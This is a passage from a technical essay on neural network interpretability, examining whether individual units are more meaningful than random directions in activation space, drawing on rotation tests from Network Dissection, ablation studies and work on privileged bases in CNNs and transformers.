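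But the top images can be coherent well before a layer has collapsed. In the ten-class example, nearly eight in ten of the top images still came from one class when the spread within each class was as large as the spread between the class means. The main class structure can also appear early. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (Truong and Phan, 2026) trained five small networks on MNIST and compared activations before and after collapse in three of them. The few dimensions that contained most of the variation were largely in place before collapse was complete, and collapse mostly reduced the small amount of variation in the remaining dimensions. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) describes an earlier result showing that even in a shallow network with random weights, the angles between images of the same class shrink faster than the angles between images of different classes.

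Complete collapse would make some of the 2013 captions difficult to explain. Hui and colleagues describe a network that learns to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five, such as animals and objects. If its activations collapsed fully on new images, every image would land on one of two points, and no classifier using those points could identify the original kind more than 20% of the time. Similarly, if all the validation images in a class landed on one point, they would score the same along every direction, and a search could not favour the white ones or those with brown heads. Captions such as "white dogs" therefore suggest that AlexNet's activations preserved differences beyond the class label.

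Images in a class can have tightly clustered activations without sharing a meaning. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites evidence that neural collapse occurs even when experimenters assign the training labels at random. With random labels, the top training images along a direction would share a label but might show a frog, a lorry and a ship. People see a theme in the top images of an ordinary classifier because its labels correspond to categories they recognise.

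Neural collapse cannot explain why the top examples look alike in BERT, which did not learn to sort sentences into a fixed set of equally common classes. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), a study of neural collapse in language models, lists balanced classes and noise-free labels among the conditions for collapse. Ordinary text meets neither condition, since some words are far more common than others and the same opening can continue in many ways. BERT and an image classifier share the more general property that nearby points tend to be similar in ways that people notice.

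### Images made for random directions

The argument from clusters depends on choosing examples from a dataset, because every image in a dataset already belongs to some cluster. Researchers can instead create an image by starting with random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels in whatever way most increases the score of a unit or direction. *Feature Visualization* applied this method to GoogLeNet, an image network trained on ImageNet, and showed the resulting images for random directions next to the top images from the dataset.

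The article's finding that random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than units, therefore draws on synthesised images as well as existing photographs. Synthesis can help separate what raises a direction's score from what merely tends to appear with it. If a direction responds to fur, for example, the top photographs will show whole dogs, while a synthesised image might show only the fur. So a coherent synthesised image is some evidence that a direction has a readable meaning of its own, beyond the cluster of images that happens to lie farthest along it.

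It is uncertain how much evidence these images provide. Without constraints, this method tends to produce noisy images full of fine patterns that people can't interpret. Researchers add constraints to make the images look more natural, but according to the article, strong constraints may make it unclear which parts of an image come from the network. Some of the coherence of an image for a random direction could therefore come from the constraints.

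A single synthesised image can also mislead. The image synthesised for one unit in GoogLeNet had eyes and curved edges, and looked like the top of a dog's head. When several images were synthesised to differ from each other, some had no eyes, but all of them had the texture of fur. The unit's dataset examples included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, repeat a more extreme example from Huszár, in which image synthesis for a neuron that responds to random noise may produce a plain grey square that looks nothing like the images that usually activate it.

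*Feature Visualization* also shows deliberately chosen combinations of units. Adding a unit for black-and-white images to a unit for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic. This shows that a mixed direction can be meaningful, but the authors had selected two readable units whose ideas combine easily. They wrote that they had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions in general, or whether any were particularly meaningful.

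### What top examples can test

Researchers can use top examples to test whether a layer places inputs that people consider similar near each other. The BERT experiment did this by comparing top-activating sentences with random ones, and the difference between 80% and 14% is too large to be due to chance. Leavitt and Morcos recommend this kind of baseline because, without one, an image can act like a Rorschach test and confirm what the researcher already believed. Top examples can also show that a label is wrong or too narrow, as the Wikipedia sentences did for neuron 221.

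Top examples are a poor test of whether units form a special basis, as the example with flowers, dogs and cars showed. The same problem arises if the ten-class layer has ten units, each active for one class and inactive for the other nine. On the scale used earlier, a unit's own class has a mean of 3.0 and the other nine classes each have a mean of −0.33. Along a random direction, the class means range from about −1.54 to 1.54. But if the spread within classes is 0.3, the top ten images usually come from a single class for both units and random directions.

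The difference appears further down the ranking. The top 1,000 images for a unit would all come from its own class. Along a random direction with the class means at their average positions, about 805 of the top 1,000 would come from the highest class, 175 from the second and 20 from the third. A person who saw only the first ten images could not see this difference.

Showing people inputs from the whole range of activations would be a fairer comparison, but it takes more work because most inputs activate a given unit only weakly. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduces this work with importance sampling, which shows raters the most informative inputs more often and corrects for the uneven sampling in the final score. Together with other savings, this lowered the estimated cost of a large study of neuron descriptions from $108,000 to $720.

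Coherent top examples don't show that a network has learned anything useful, either. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) includes a feature from a language model whose weights were random except for its word embeddings. The feature's top examples all contain the letters "lat", in words as different as "latimes" and "superlativeness". As the title says, automated scores don't reliably distinguish trained networks from random ones.

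Top examples also cannot show whether the rest of the network uses a direction. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of how networks store more features than they have dimensions, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a feature that is easy to describe in words may play no part in the network's computation.

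## Scoring units and rotated units against labelled concepts

People who read a list of top examples decide for themselves what counts as a theme, and they see only a tiny part of the data. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, avoided both problems by comparing each unit's activations with photographs whose contents were already labelled. To re-examine the 2013 claim, they then rotated the axes of a layer and scored the new directions the same way. The rotated directions matched far fewer concepts than the units did.

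### How the method scores a unit

The method needs images with labels for individual pixels. Bau and colleagues assembled a collection called Broden by merging five existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and scenes. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". On average, a scene label has 38 images, an object label has 491 and a colour label has 59,250. Colours have so many because a program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names.

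The units belong to convolutional layers. Each of these units applies one filter at every position in the image, so it produces a coarse map of activations instead of a single number. For each unit k, the researchers:

1. run all the Broden images through the network and collect the unit's activations at every position;
2. find the threshold T_k that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed;
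3. enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels where it reaches T_k, which gives the unit's mask, M_k(x);
4. compare the mask with L_c(x), the pixels labelled with concept c.

The comparison uses a ratio called intersection over union,

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The numerator counts the pixels in both the mask and the concept, and the denominator counts the pixels in at least one of them. Both sums run over all images with labels of the same category as c. This is the same ratio that separated "pet" from "animal" in the example from Oikarinen and colleagues, except that the example counted whole images instead of pixels.

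For example, suppose the collection has three images, and we want to know how well a unit matches the label "lamp".

| Image | Pixels in the mask | Lamp pixels | In both | In either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 80 | 20 | 110 |

The score is 20/110, or about 0.18. On the first image alone it would be 20/50, or 0.4. The full score is lower because the unit missed the lamp in the second image and marked pixels in the third, which has no lamp. Someone who saw only the first image would not know about either mistake.

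Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its score for that concept exceeds 0.04. If a unit exceeds the threshold for several concepts, they keep only the one with the highest score. They summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects.

A mask unrelated to a concept would usually score well below the cut-off of 0.04. It would contain about 0.5% of the concept's pixels, and the union of the two is at least as large as the concept, so the score would be at most about 0.005, an eighth of the cut-off. Choosing the best of 1,197 concepts makes a high score by chance more likely, so the real margin is smaller. The small masks also limit how high a score can be. If a label covers more than an eighth of all pixels, a unit can't score above 0.04 for it, even if its whole mask lies inside the labelled area.

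A unit with a modest score can still be a useful detector. Bau, Zhu and colleagues applied a later version of the method to VGG-16 in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). The network had been trained to recognise scenes, and none of its training labels was "airplane". One unit's overlap with airplanes was only 0.09, but a threshold on its highest activation in each image separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy (chance is 50%).

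The 2017 researchers also asked people to check the labels. Raters saw 15 images for each unit, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. In the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognising AlexNet, raters accepted a human-written description for 194 of the 256 units. For these 194 units, a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the method's labels. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the method's labels, partly because Broden has too few words for the simple colours and textures in that layer. The method is therefore more reliable in the high layers that the 2013 claim is about, but its labels there are still worse than human descriptions.

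### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses about why interpretable units exist. The first is that concepts appear in most directions of activation space, so units are interpretable only because almost any direction would be. They call this the "default assumption" and quote Szegedy and colleagues' statement that there is "no distinction" between units and random combinations of units. The second is that interpretable directions are unusual, and training aligns the units with them.

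These hypotheses predict different effects of rotating the axes. If most directions are interpretable, a rotation should change which concepts have detectors but leave their number about the same. If the units are special, the number should fall.

They tested conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205, which contains 2.4 million photographs sorted into 205 kinds of scene. The layer has 256 units. They drew the rotation Q uniformly at random from all rotations by filling a 256 × 256 matrix with independent normal draws and making its columns perpendicular and of length one. Each rotated direction mixes all 256 units, with a typical weight of about 1/16 on each. The mixture is the same at every position in the image, so a rotated direction has an activation map, and they can score it the same way they score a unit.

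The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original one.

Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, Q^α, where α runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full rotation). In a layer of two units, if Q turned the axes by 60 degrees, Q^0.5 would turn them by 30. In a layer of 256 units, Q turns the axes in many separate planes, and Q^α turns them by a fraction α of the full angle in each. The number of unique detectors fell steadily as the rotation grew. If the units' axes were no different from other axes, there would be no reason to expect this decline.

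The drop is only in readability, because a rotation removes no information. Later layers can learn to use the rotated activations with almost no loss of accuracy.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the paper, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on ImageNet and on Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene. The number of unique detectors fell for both, which suggests that the earlier result did not depend on an unlucky rotation or an unusual network. The number fell further for Places365, which they attribute to that network having more interpretable units at the start. The ImageNet result is more relevant here because the AlexNet in the 2013 experiment was also trained on ImageNet.

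These results are strong evidence against the first hypothesis, at least for this kind of layer and this measure of interpretability. But the rotated layer still had about a fifth as many unique detectors as the original, so a researcher who looked at enough random directions would find some that match concepts.

The second hypothesis also goes further than the evidence, because it includes the claim that the native basis represents a meaningful decomposition that the network has learned. The drop shows that units match labelled concepts better than random mixtures do, but some other set of directions might match them better still. Bau and colleagues themselves mention earlier findings that a concept often aligns with a combination of several units.

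### Coherent top images with low overlap

Zhou and colleagues also compared the unit that best detected each of five concepts with the rotated direction that best detected it. For most of these concepts, the unit had higher overlap and more convincing top images. But for some, such as heads, the rotated direction's top images looked highly consistent even though its overlap with the concept across the whole dataset was lower.

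This helps reconcile the two studies. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the very top of each ranking, whereas the overlap score depends on all of the top 0.5% of activations and on every instance of the concept that the mask misses.

The example with separate units for flowers, dogs and cars shows how the two measures can disagree. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs of each kind, with activations spread evenly from 0 to 10 on the matching unit, and that we select the 300 photographs with the highest scores. For the dog unit, all 300 are dogs. Counting whole photographs instead of pixels, its overlap with "dog" is

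300 / 1,000 = 0.30

Along the mixed direction (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), the top 62 photographs are all dogs as well, so a person looking at the first ten or even the first fifty would see no difference. Below that point, flowers begin to appear. The 300 selected photographs turn out to contain about 177 dogs and 123 flowers, which gives an overlap of

177 / (1,000 + 123) = 0.16

The mixed direction's score is about half the unit's, although both have perfect top images. The ten-class example showed a similar difference further down the ranking.

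However, there is little evidence from the real network for this reconciliation. Zhou and colleagues give heads as one example among the concepts they chose to display, but they do not report how many rotated directions had coherent top images and low overlap. We know that such cases exist, but not how much of the 80% drop they account for. The raters who checked the units' labels did not judge the rotated directions, so we also don't know whether people and the overlap score disagree about them more generally.

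### What the number of detectors leaves out

The number of detectors includes only units that score above a cut-off, so it can fall much faster than the scores themselves. The 80% drop therefore doesn't mean that rotated directions are 80% less meaningful. For example, suppose five units detect five different concepts with scores of 0.045, 0.048, 0.052, 0.056 and 0.10. If a rotation reduced every score by a third, only the last would stay above the cut-off of 0.04, and the number of detectors would fall by 80%. Many real scores are close to the cut-off. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) found an average best score of 0.059 among the units of the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, another scene-recognition network. Bau and colleagues say that changing the cut-off does not affect how networks rank against each other, but the size of the drop could still depend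 on it.

Counting unique concepts also hides duplicates. If twenty rotated directions all matched "sky", they would add only one to the total. Some of the drop could therefore come from rotated directions matching the same few concepts, rather than matching none.

The vocabulary is a more serious limitation, because a unit that responds to something Broden has no label for will score badly even if it responds consistently. For one unit, Mu and Andreas found that the best single label was "bullring", with a score of 0.05. They searched for combinations of labels joined by "and", "or" and "not", and found that the unit responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. A combination of three labels raised its score to 0.12, and ten labels raised it to 0.17. Another unit responds to vertical rails, which Broden has no label for, so the best description available was "cradle or autobus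 or fire escape".

A limited vocabulary lowers the scores of both units and rotated directions, so it could explain the drop only if rotation tends to produce directions whose meanings are missing from Broden. This is possible, since a mixture of units might well represent a combination of concepts. Szegedy and colleagues captioned one random direction "white dogs", which no single label in Broden would capture. One could test this by scoring rotated directions against combinations of labels, as Mu and Andreas did for units. The maximum length of the combinations would need to be the same for both, because longer combinations raise scores in general. In Mu and Andreas's study, the average score rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten.

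The overlap score also ignores most of the activation range, although it includes much lower activations than the 2013 experiment did. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each unit's activations into five ranges and looked for the best combination of labels in each. They warn that considering only the top activations can make a layer seem uninterpretable when it is interpretable at lower activations, or the reverse. One unit in ResNet-18 matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. They inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. Mu and Andreas had estimated 31% from the highest activations alone.

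Both figures depend on the researchers' own judgement. The results for the lowest activations also call for caution, because their labels were often vague combinations such as "black or blue or grey", which the method also gave to untrained networks. The rotation test shows that units have an advantage over rotated directions near the top of the activation range. Testing whether that advantage continues at lower activations would require the same five-range analysis of rotated directions.

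### The last hidden layer and later networks

AlexNet has two more hidden layers between conv5 and the output. Both are fully connected, meaning each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Szegedy and colleagues did not say exactly which AlexNet layer they used, so the rotation test may concern a different layer from theirs.

Network Dissection can't be applied unchanged to a fully connected layer, because each unit there has a single activation per image rather than a map that can be compared with labelled pixels. Mu and Andreas compared whole inputs instead, using the last hidden layer of a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They counted a unit as active when its value was above zero, and compared the sentence pairs that activated it with those that fit a label such as "the second sentence contains the word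 'sitting'". They scored only units, so their results don't show whether random directions would score lower. A limited search found no rotation test like Network Dissection's on a fully connected layer, though one may exist.

The gap matters less for ResNets, a later family of image networks. A ResNet averages its last convolutional output over all positions and passes the result directly to the classifier. Averaging and rotating give the same result in either order, so the directions in the last convolutional output are also the directions in the last hidden layer.

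The same search found one later repeat of the rotation test on newer image networks. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) used it to test whether the units' advantage depends on ReLU, the function that sets negative activations to zero. They proved that an invertible linear transformation before ReLU has the same effect as some linear transformation after it only if the first one reorders the units, multiplies each by a positive number, or does both. Rotations generally fail this condition. For example, ReLU turns both (−1, 1) and (0, 1) into (0, 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees first changes the two points to (−1.41, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71), which ReLU turns into (0, 0) and (0, 0.71). No transformation of the single point (0, 1) could produce both. Without ReLU, every invertible linear transformation has a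 match, so the units' axes have no such special status.

This led Godfrey and colleagues to expect that rotation would reduce interpretability only in layers with ReLU. They compared three networks trained on ImageNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies ReLU to the output of each block of layers, the share of interpretable units fell with greater rotation, as it had in AlexNet. In a ResNet-50 that they trained without ReLU on these outputs, the share stayed about level. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no ReLU there, the share rose.

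Duplicates can't explain the drop in the ordinary ResNet-50 result, because it measures the share of units that match some concept rather than the number of different concepts. But the result still depends on Broden's labels, the 0.04 cut-off and the top 0.5% of activations. Godfrey and colleagues describe the layer only as the "residual output", so they may not have rotated the last block, where the result would apply most directly to the last hidden layer.

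The comparison between networks with and without ReLU is also confounded, because the two networks without it had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, so a rotation could remove fewer of them. This could explain why the share stayed level in the modified ResNet-50, but not why it rose in ConvNeXt. Godfrey and colleagues found a similar rise in a layer inside the blocks of the modified ResNet-50, and described it as surprising.

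Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, may also affect the number of unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues found far fewer in an AlexNet trained with it, even though the network was slightly more accurate. They suggested that the rescaling makes it easier for the axes to rotate as the network learns. They did not test this explanation, and it is incomplete, because ResNets also use batch normalization and had the most unique detectors of the five network families they compared.

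## Whether the network depends on its own axes

Network Dissection showed that rotating a layer's axes makes them harder for people to label, but the network may not rely on the original axes. Whether it does depends on which steps of the computation act on the layer as a whole and which act on each unit separately.

### What a rotation leaves unchanged

The output scores are Wφ(x) + b, where each row of the matrix W holds the weights for one class. If Q is a rotation and Qᵀ is the reverse rotation, then

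Wφ(x) + b = (WQᵀ)(Qφ(x)) + b

This is the example with the cat and the dog in general form, with WQᵀ as the rotated weights.

Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. This doesn't favour the units' axes either, because a rotation preserves the length of each row of W. In that example, the weights (1, −1) became (−0.2, −1.4), and the squares add up to 2 in both cases. (A penalty on absolute values would distinguish them, since those add up to 2 and 1.6.)

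*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) makes the same argument for a whole linear network with one hidden layer, which computes W₂W₁x. If Q is a rotation matrix, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Qᵀ rotates the hidden layer but leaves the output the same, so an individual unit could represent anything that any other direction could.

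The conclusion from 2013 would be correct for this network if its initial weights were independent normal draws and it learned by plain gradient descent, which moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. No step of training would then favour one set of axes, so the network's units would in effect be random directions.

### Operations on single units

Most networks include at least one operation that acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU sets each unit's negative values to zero. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Adam, a widely used training method, adjusts its step size separately for each weight.

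The cat from the earlier example shows why the effect of dropout depends on the choice of axes. Its score is +3 in both coordinate systems. Switching off unit 1 changes the score to −1, and switching off unit 2 changes it to +4. In the rotated coordinates, switching off the first axis gives 3.64 and switching off the second gives −0.64. Two networks with identical outputs would therefore make different errors under dropout, and training would change them differently.

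Suppose the error rises fastest in the direction (3, 1). Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, changing the first weight three times as much as the second. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been, so its first step changes both weights by the same amount, along (1, 1). If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again changes both coordinates equally. Rotating this step back gives (1.41, 0), which changes only the first weight. Gradient descent takes the same step in either coordinate system.

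ReLU, dropout and Adam can each create a privileged basis. Bird uses the term more generally for any set of directions that some property of the model singles out. These directions don't have to be the units, and there can be more or fewer of them than the layer has dimensions. A privileged basis makes the network's concepts more likely to line up with particular axes, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, or that people will be able to name what those axes represent.

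In the image classifier AlexNet, ReLU produces the last hidden layer's activations, φ(x), from its weighted sums. Dropout then switches off some of the units during training, and a linear map is applied to what remains. ReLU depends on the layer's axes because it acts on each unit separately, whereas a rotation of φ(x) can be offset by rotating the linear map's weights.

### Rotation before and after ReLU

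The effect of a rotation therefore depends on whether it comes before or after ReLU. Suppose a layer has two units whose pre-activations, the values that enter ReLU, are (1.41, −2.83) for one input and (0.71, −3.54) for another.

| Operation | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | (1.41, −2.83) | (0.71, −3.54) |
| ReLU only | (1.41, 0) | (0.71, 0) |
| ReLU, then a rotation by 45 degrees | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
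| Rotation by 45 degrees | (3, −1) | (3, −2) |
| Rotation by 45 degrees, then ReLU | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |

Without the rotation, ReLU produces different outputs for the two inputs. If the rotation comes after ReLU, the outputs still differ, and the next layer's weights can undo the rotation. But if the rotation comes first, the inputs differ only in the coordinate that ReLU sets to zero, so they become identical and no later layer can distinguish them.

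Rotating before ReLU can also help. In the earlier example, ReLU merged the points (−1, 1) and (0, 1) unless they were rotated first. ReLU discards some differences whichever axes are used, so the original axes are better only if training has arranged the pre-activations so that ReLU mostly discards differences that don't matter for the task.

This explains why two experiments that both rotated a layer and retrained the rest had opposite results. Zhou and colleagues rotated AlexNet's activations after ReLU. They took a network trained on Places365 and froze it up to pool5, the output of the last convolutional layer after ReLU and max pooling, which keeps the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. They then reset the three layers above pool5 and retrained them, once on the original activations and once on randomly rotated ones.

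| Network | Accuracy on Places365 |
|---|---|
| Before retraining | 50.3% |
| Retrained on the original activations | 51.9% |
| Retrained on the rotated activations | 51.7% |

The difference of 0.2 percentage points is small, and with one figure for each condition it could easily be chance. A large effect would be surprising, because the first retrained layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs and so can undo the rotation exactly. If its initial weights are independent normal draws, they also suit both sets of axes equally well.

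Brown and colleagues instead rotated the pre-activations of a convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 92% accuracy. They applied a random rotation to the first layer's pre-activations, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. They then did the same to the second layer while keeping the first frozen, and continued through the network.

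Retraining could not make up for the rotations. Accuracy fell markedly, and the error grew as the rotations reached later layers. The paper shows these errors only in a graph. Some of the growth could come from damage accumulating over several rotated layers, but when the researchers rotated and froze one layer at a time, the error again rose significantly and was worse for deeper layers.

Rotating the layers increased the error about as much as using untrained layers with random weights, even though the rotated layers kept their trained weights and a rotation removes no information from the pre-activations. Most of the benefit of training those layers therefore seems to have come from how the pre-activations were positioned relative to the axes on which the nonlinear function acts.

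The experiment shows that a trained layer fits the axes it was trained with much better than random ones. It doesn't show that only one set of axes would work. Brown and colleagues froze the rotated layer, so its weights could not adapt to the new axes, and they also found that separately trained networks do not end up with the same axes.

Szegedy and colleagues used φ(x) to calculate scores along random directions. In AlexNet, φ(x) comes after ReLU, so their procedure is like the harmless rotation. One can describe φ(x) equally well along any axes, even though the network needed particular axes to compute it.

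### Removing units and random directions

Researchers can also test dependence by removing part of a trained network, which they call ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set units to zero in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They wanted to know whether the units that people find easiest to interpret are also the most important, and they measured each unit's class selectivity as

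(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 8 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.6. The measure is 0 for a unit that is equally active for every class and 1 for a unit that is active for only one.

A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage removing it did. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, but nearly all of this effect came from early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units, or on the inputs that most activate a unit, may be misleading.

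"On the importance of single directions for generalization" tested random directions by adding noise to all the units at once, scaled to each unit's normal variation, rather than by removing random directions one at a time. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels were more sensitive to this noise than networks trained on true labels, and they also lost accuracy faster when units were removed. But noise in every unit disturbs every direction, so the results don't show whether removing one unit does more damage than removing one random direction.

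Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that most of the damage does not show up in overall accuracy. In an AlexNet trained on Places365, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, losing 23 percentage points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points.

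For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10% in at least one class. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. Removing more selective units also tended to cause larger drops in the class most affected. Both studies can be right, because Morcos and colleagues measured overall accuracy.

The largest drop among 365 classes will often look substantial just because there are so many classes, so the comparison needs a control. As a control in their 2018 reply, Zhou and colleagues removed a single random direction by rotating the layer at random, setting one rotated coordinate to zero and rotating back. They did this in conv5 of AlexNet and in layer4 of ResNet-18, its last group of convolutional layers.

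Removing units caused larger drops in accuracy on single classes than removing random directions did. It also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was so small that the researchers had to magnify their graph's scale to show it.

The algebra of a linear readout helps explain this pattern. Removing the direction v from φ(x) takes away ⟨w_k, v⟩⟨φ(x), v⟩ from the score of class k. If we add up these contributions over any complete set of perpendicular axes v₁, …, v_n, we get

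Σ ⟨w_k, v_i⟩⟨φ(x), v_i⟩ = ⟨w_k, φ(x)⟩

The contributions to a score add up to the same total for every set of axes. In the cat example, the units contribute 4 and −1 and the rotated axes contribute −0.64 and 3.64, and both pairs add up to 3. So when a linear classifier is applied directly to the layer, removing a unit lowers a score by the same amount on average as removing a rotated axis. The sets can differ only in how evenly the total is divided among their axes.

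Suppose a class gets its entire score of 10 from one unit in a layer of 512. Removing that unit eliminates the score, while removing any of the other 511 has no effect. After a random rotation, each axis contributes about 0.02 on average, so removing any one of them would hardly change the score. If each class depends on relatively few units, removing a unit should therefore cause larger drops in single classes than removing a random direction. This reasoning applies most directly to ResNet-18, where the classifier's input is an average of layer4's output.

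Experiments that remove units can also underestimate how much a network needs the information those units carry. If two units are copies, removing either may do little harm because the other remains. Zhou and colleagues partly addressed this by removing several units in succession, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units reduced accuracy on that class by about 28%, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen units had a negligible effect.

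Dropout makes a class depend less on single units. When the same researchers trained an AlexNet with half of the conv5 units switched off at each step, the largest drops in class accuracy from removing a unit became much smaller. The layer also had fewer units that matched a labelled concept, and the network was 2% less accurate. Dropout therefore makes the units' axes a privileged basis, but it discourages the network from relying on any one of them and can make individual units less readable.

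### Training without selective units

Ablation shows what a trained network uses, but another network might have learned the task differently. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this possibility by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised the units' average class selectivity.

They first penalised selectivity in a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22, and accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. With a stronger penalty, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without any penalty. Accuracy fell below that level only with even stronger penalties. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting they tried, and the strongest setting reduced it to about 25%.

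A network could satisfy the penalty by rotating its selectivity away from the units, so that each unit looks unselective but some linear combination of units still picks out a class. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective combination in each layer. In most layers, its selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, so the network had reduced selectivity in every direction. They found the same result when they compared the networks' activations while ignoring rotations.

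In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. This is unsurprising, because a linear classifier can work only if some directions near the output separate the classes. The general finding is therefore weakest close to the last hidden layer, where some directions may still be highly selective even if they don't coincide with units.

These results don't rule out units that represent concepts. A bed detector is active for bedrooms, youth hostels and other classes, which lowers its class selectivity even if it detects beds well. Leavitt and Morcos showed that networks can classify images well without units devoted to single classes. They did not test whether networks can also classify well without units that match objects, parts or textures.

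### Changing which axes the nonlinear function acts on

If units are special because nonlinear functions act on them, making those functions act along other axes should move the special directions too. Bird tested this with small autoencoders for MNIST and CIFAR, using activation functions that act along a chosen set of directions instead of the units. In one network, a layer of 24 units had 48 such directions, which rarely coincided with the units' axes.

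Bird measured where the activations pointed by counting how many lay within a cone around a given direction. With the setting he used for MNIST, the cone included everything within about 26 degrees of that direction. He then rotated the cone through the plane containing two of the chosen directions. If activations cluster around those directions, the count rises and falls as the cone passes them.

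After training, the counts peaked at the directions along which the function acted. Before training, they were low and showed no such pattern. In a comparison with a smaller network of 10 units, neither random axes nor the units' own axes produced this pattern. There was one small peak near a unit's axis, which Bird suggests may have been a coincidence.

The design rules out several other explanations. Bird trained the networks by gradient descent with momentum rather than Adam, and he used no dropout or normalisation. The layer he measured had no activation function immediately before it, so the arrangement could not have been imposed directly by the function and had to be learned in the weights during training. This is good causal evidence that the choice of activation function determines which axes the activations align with, at least in small autoencoders.

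The evidence about what the directions mean is weaker. Bird found directions in a CIFAR network that seemed to respond to sky and water, vehicles, or eyes, but he picked these examples by hand and describes the interpretations as subjective. The alignment was also uneven. Around some directions, the cone included about 90% of the data, while around many others it included almost none.

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) studied a layer that, like the last hidden layer of a classifier, has a nonlinear function before it and a linear readout after it. They generated data in 25 clusters, each with its own rule for computing the answer. They then trained networks with 4,096 hidden units to predict the answer without cluster labels.

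With ReLU, about 16% of the active units specialised, meaning that their input weights aligned closely with the features of a single cluster, compared with none when the weights pointed in random directions. About two-thirds of the specialised units got more than half of their total squared activation from their own cluster. With GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, about 78% of active units specialised, but fewer than half of those responded mainly to their own cluster.

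In this first experiment, the clusters' features lay along the coordinate axes of the input, which could have made specialisation easier. The hidden units still specialised when the researchers removed that restriction. However, the researchers did not compare the units with rotated directions in the layer, so we can't tell from these results how much more specialised the units were than mixtures of units.

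### Adam and the residual stream

Researchers can use transformers, the networks behind most language models, to separate the effects of the training method from those of ReLU. Each layer of a transformer reads from a shared vector, called the residual stream, through one linear map and adds its result through another. The last hidden layer is the final state of this vector. No function like ReLU acts on the vector directly, so by the symmetry argument its coordinates should be no different from random directions.

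In practice, a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other, according to earlier findings discussed in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023). In the paper's own model, which had 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates with unusually large values.

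They measured this using kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. For a single activation vector with coordinates a_i and average ā, it is

average of (a_i − ā)⁴ / [average of (a_i − ā)²]²

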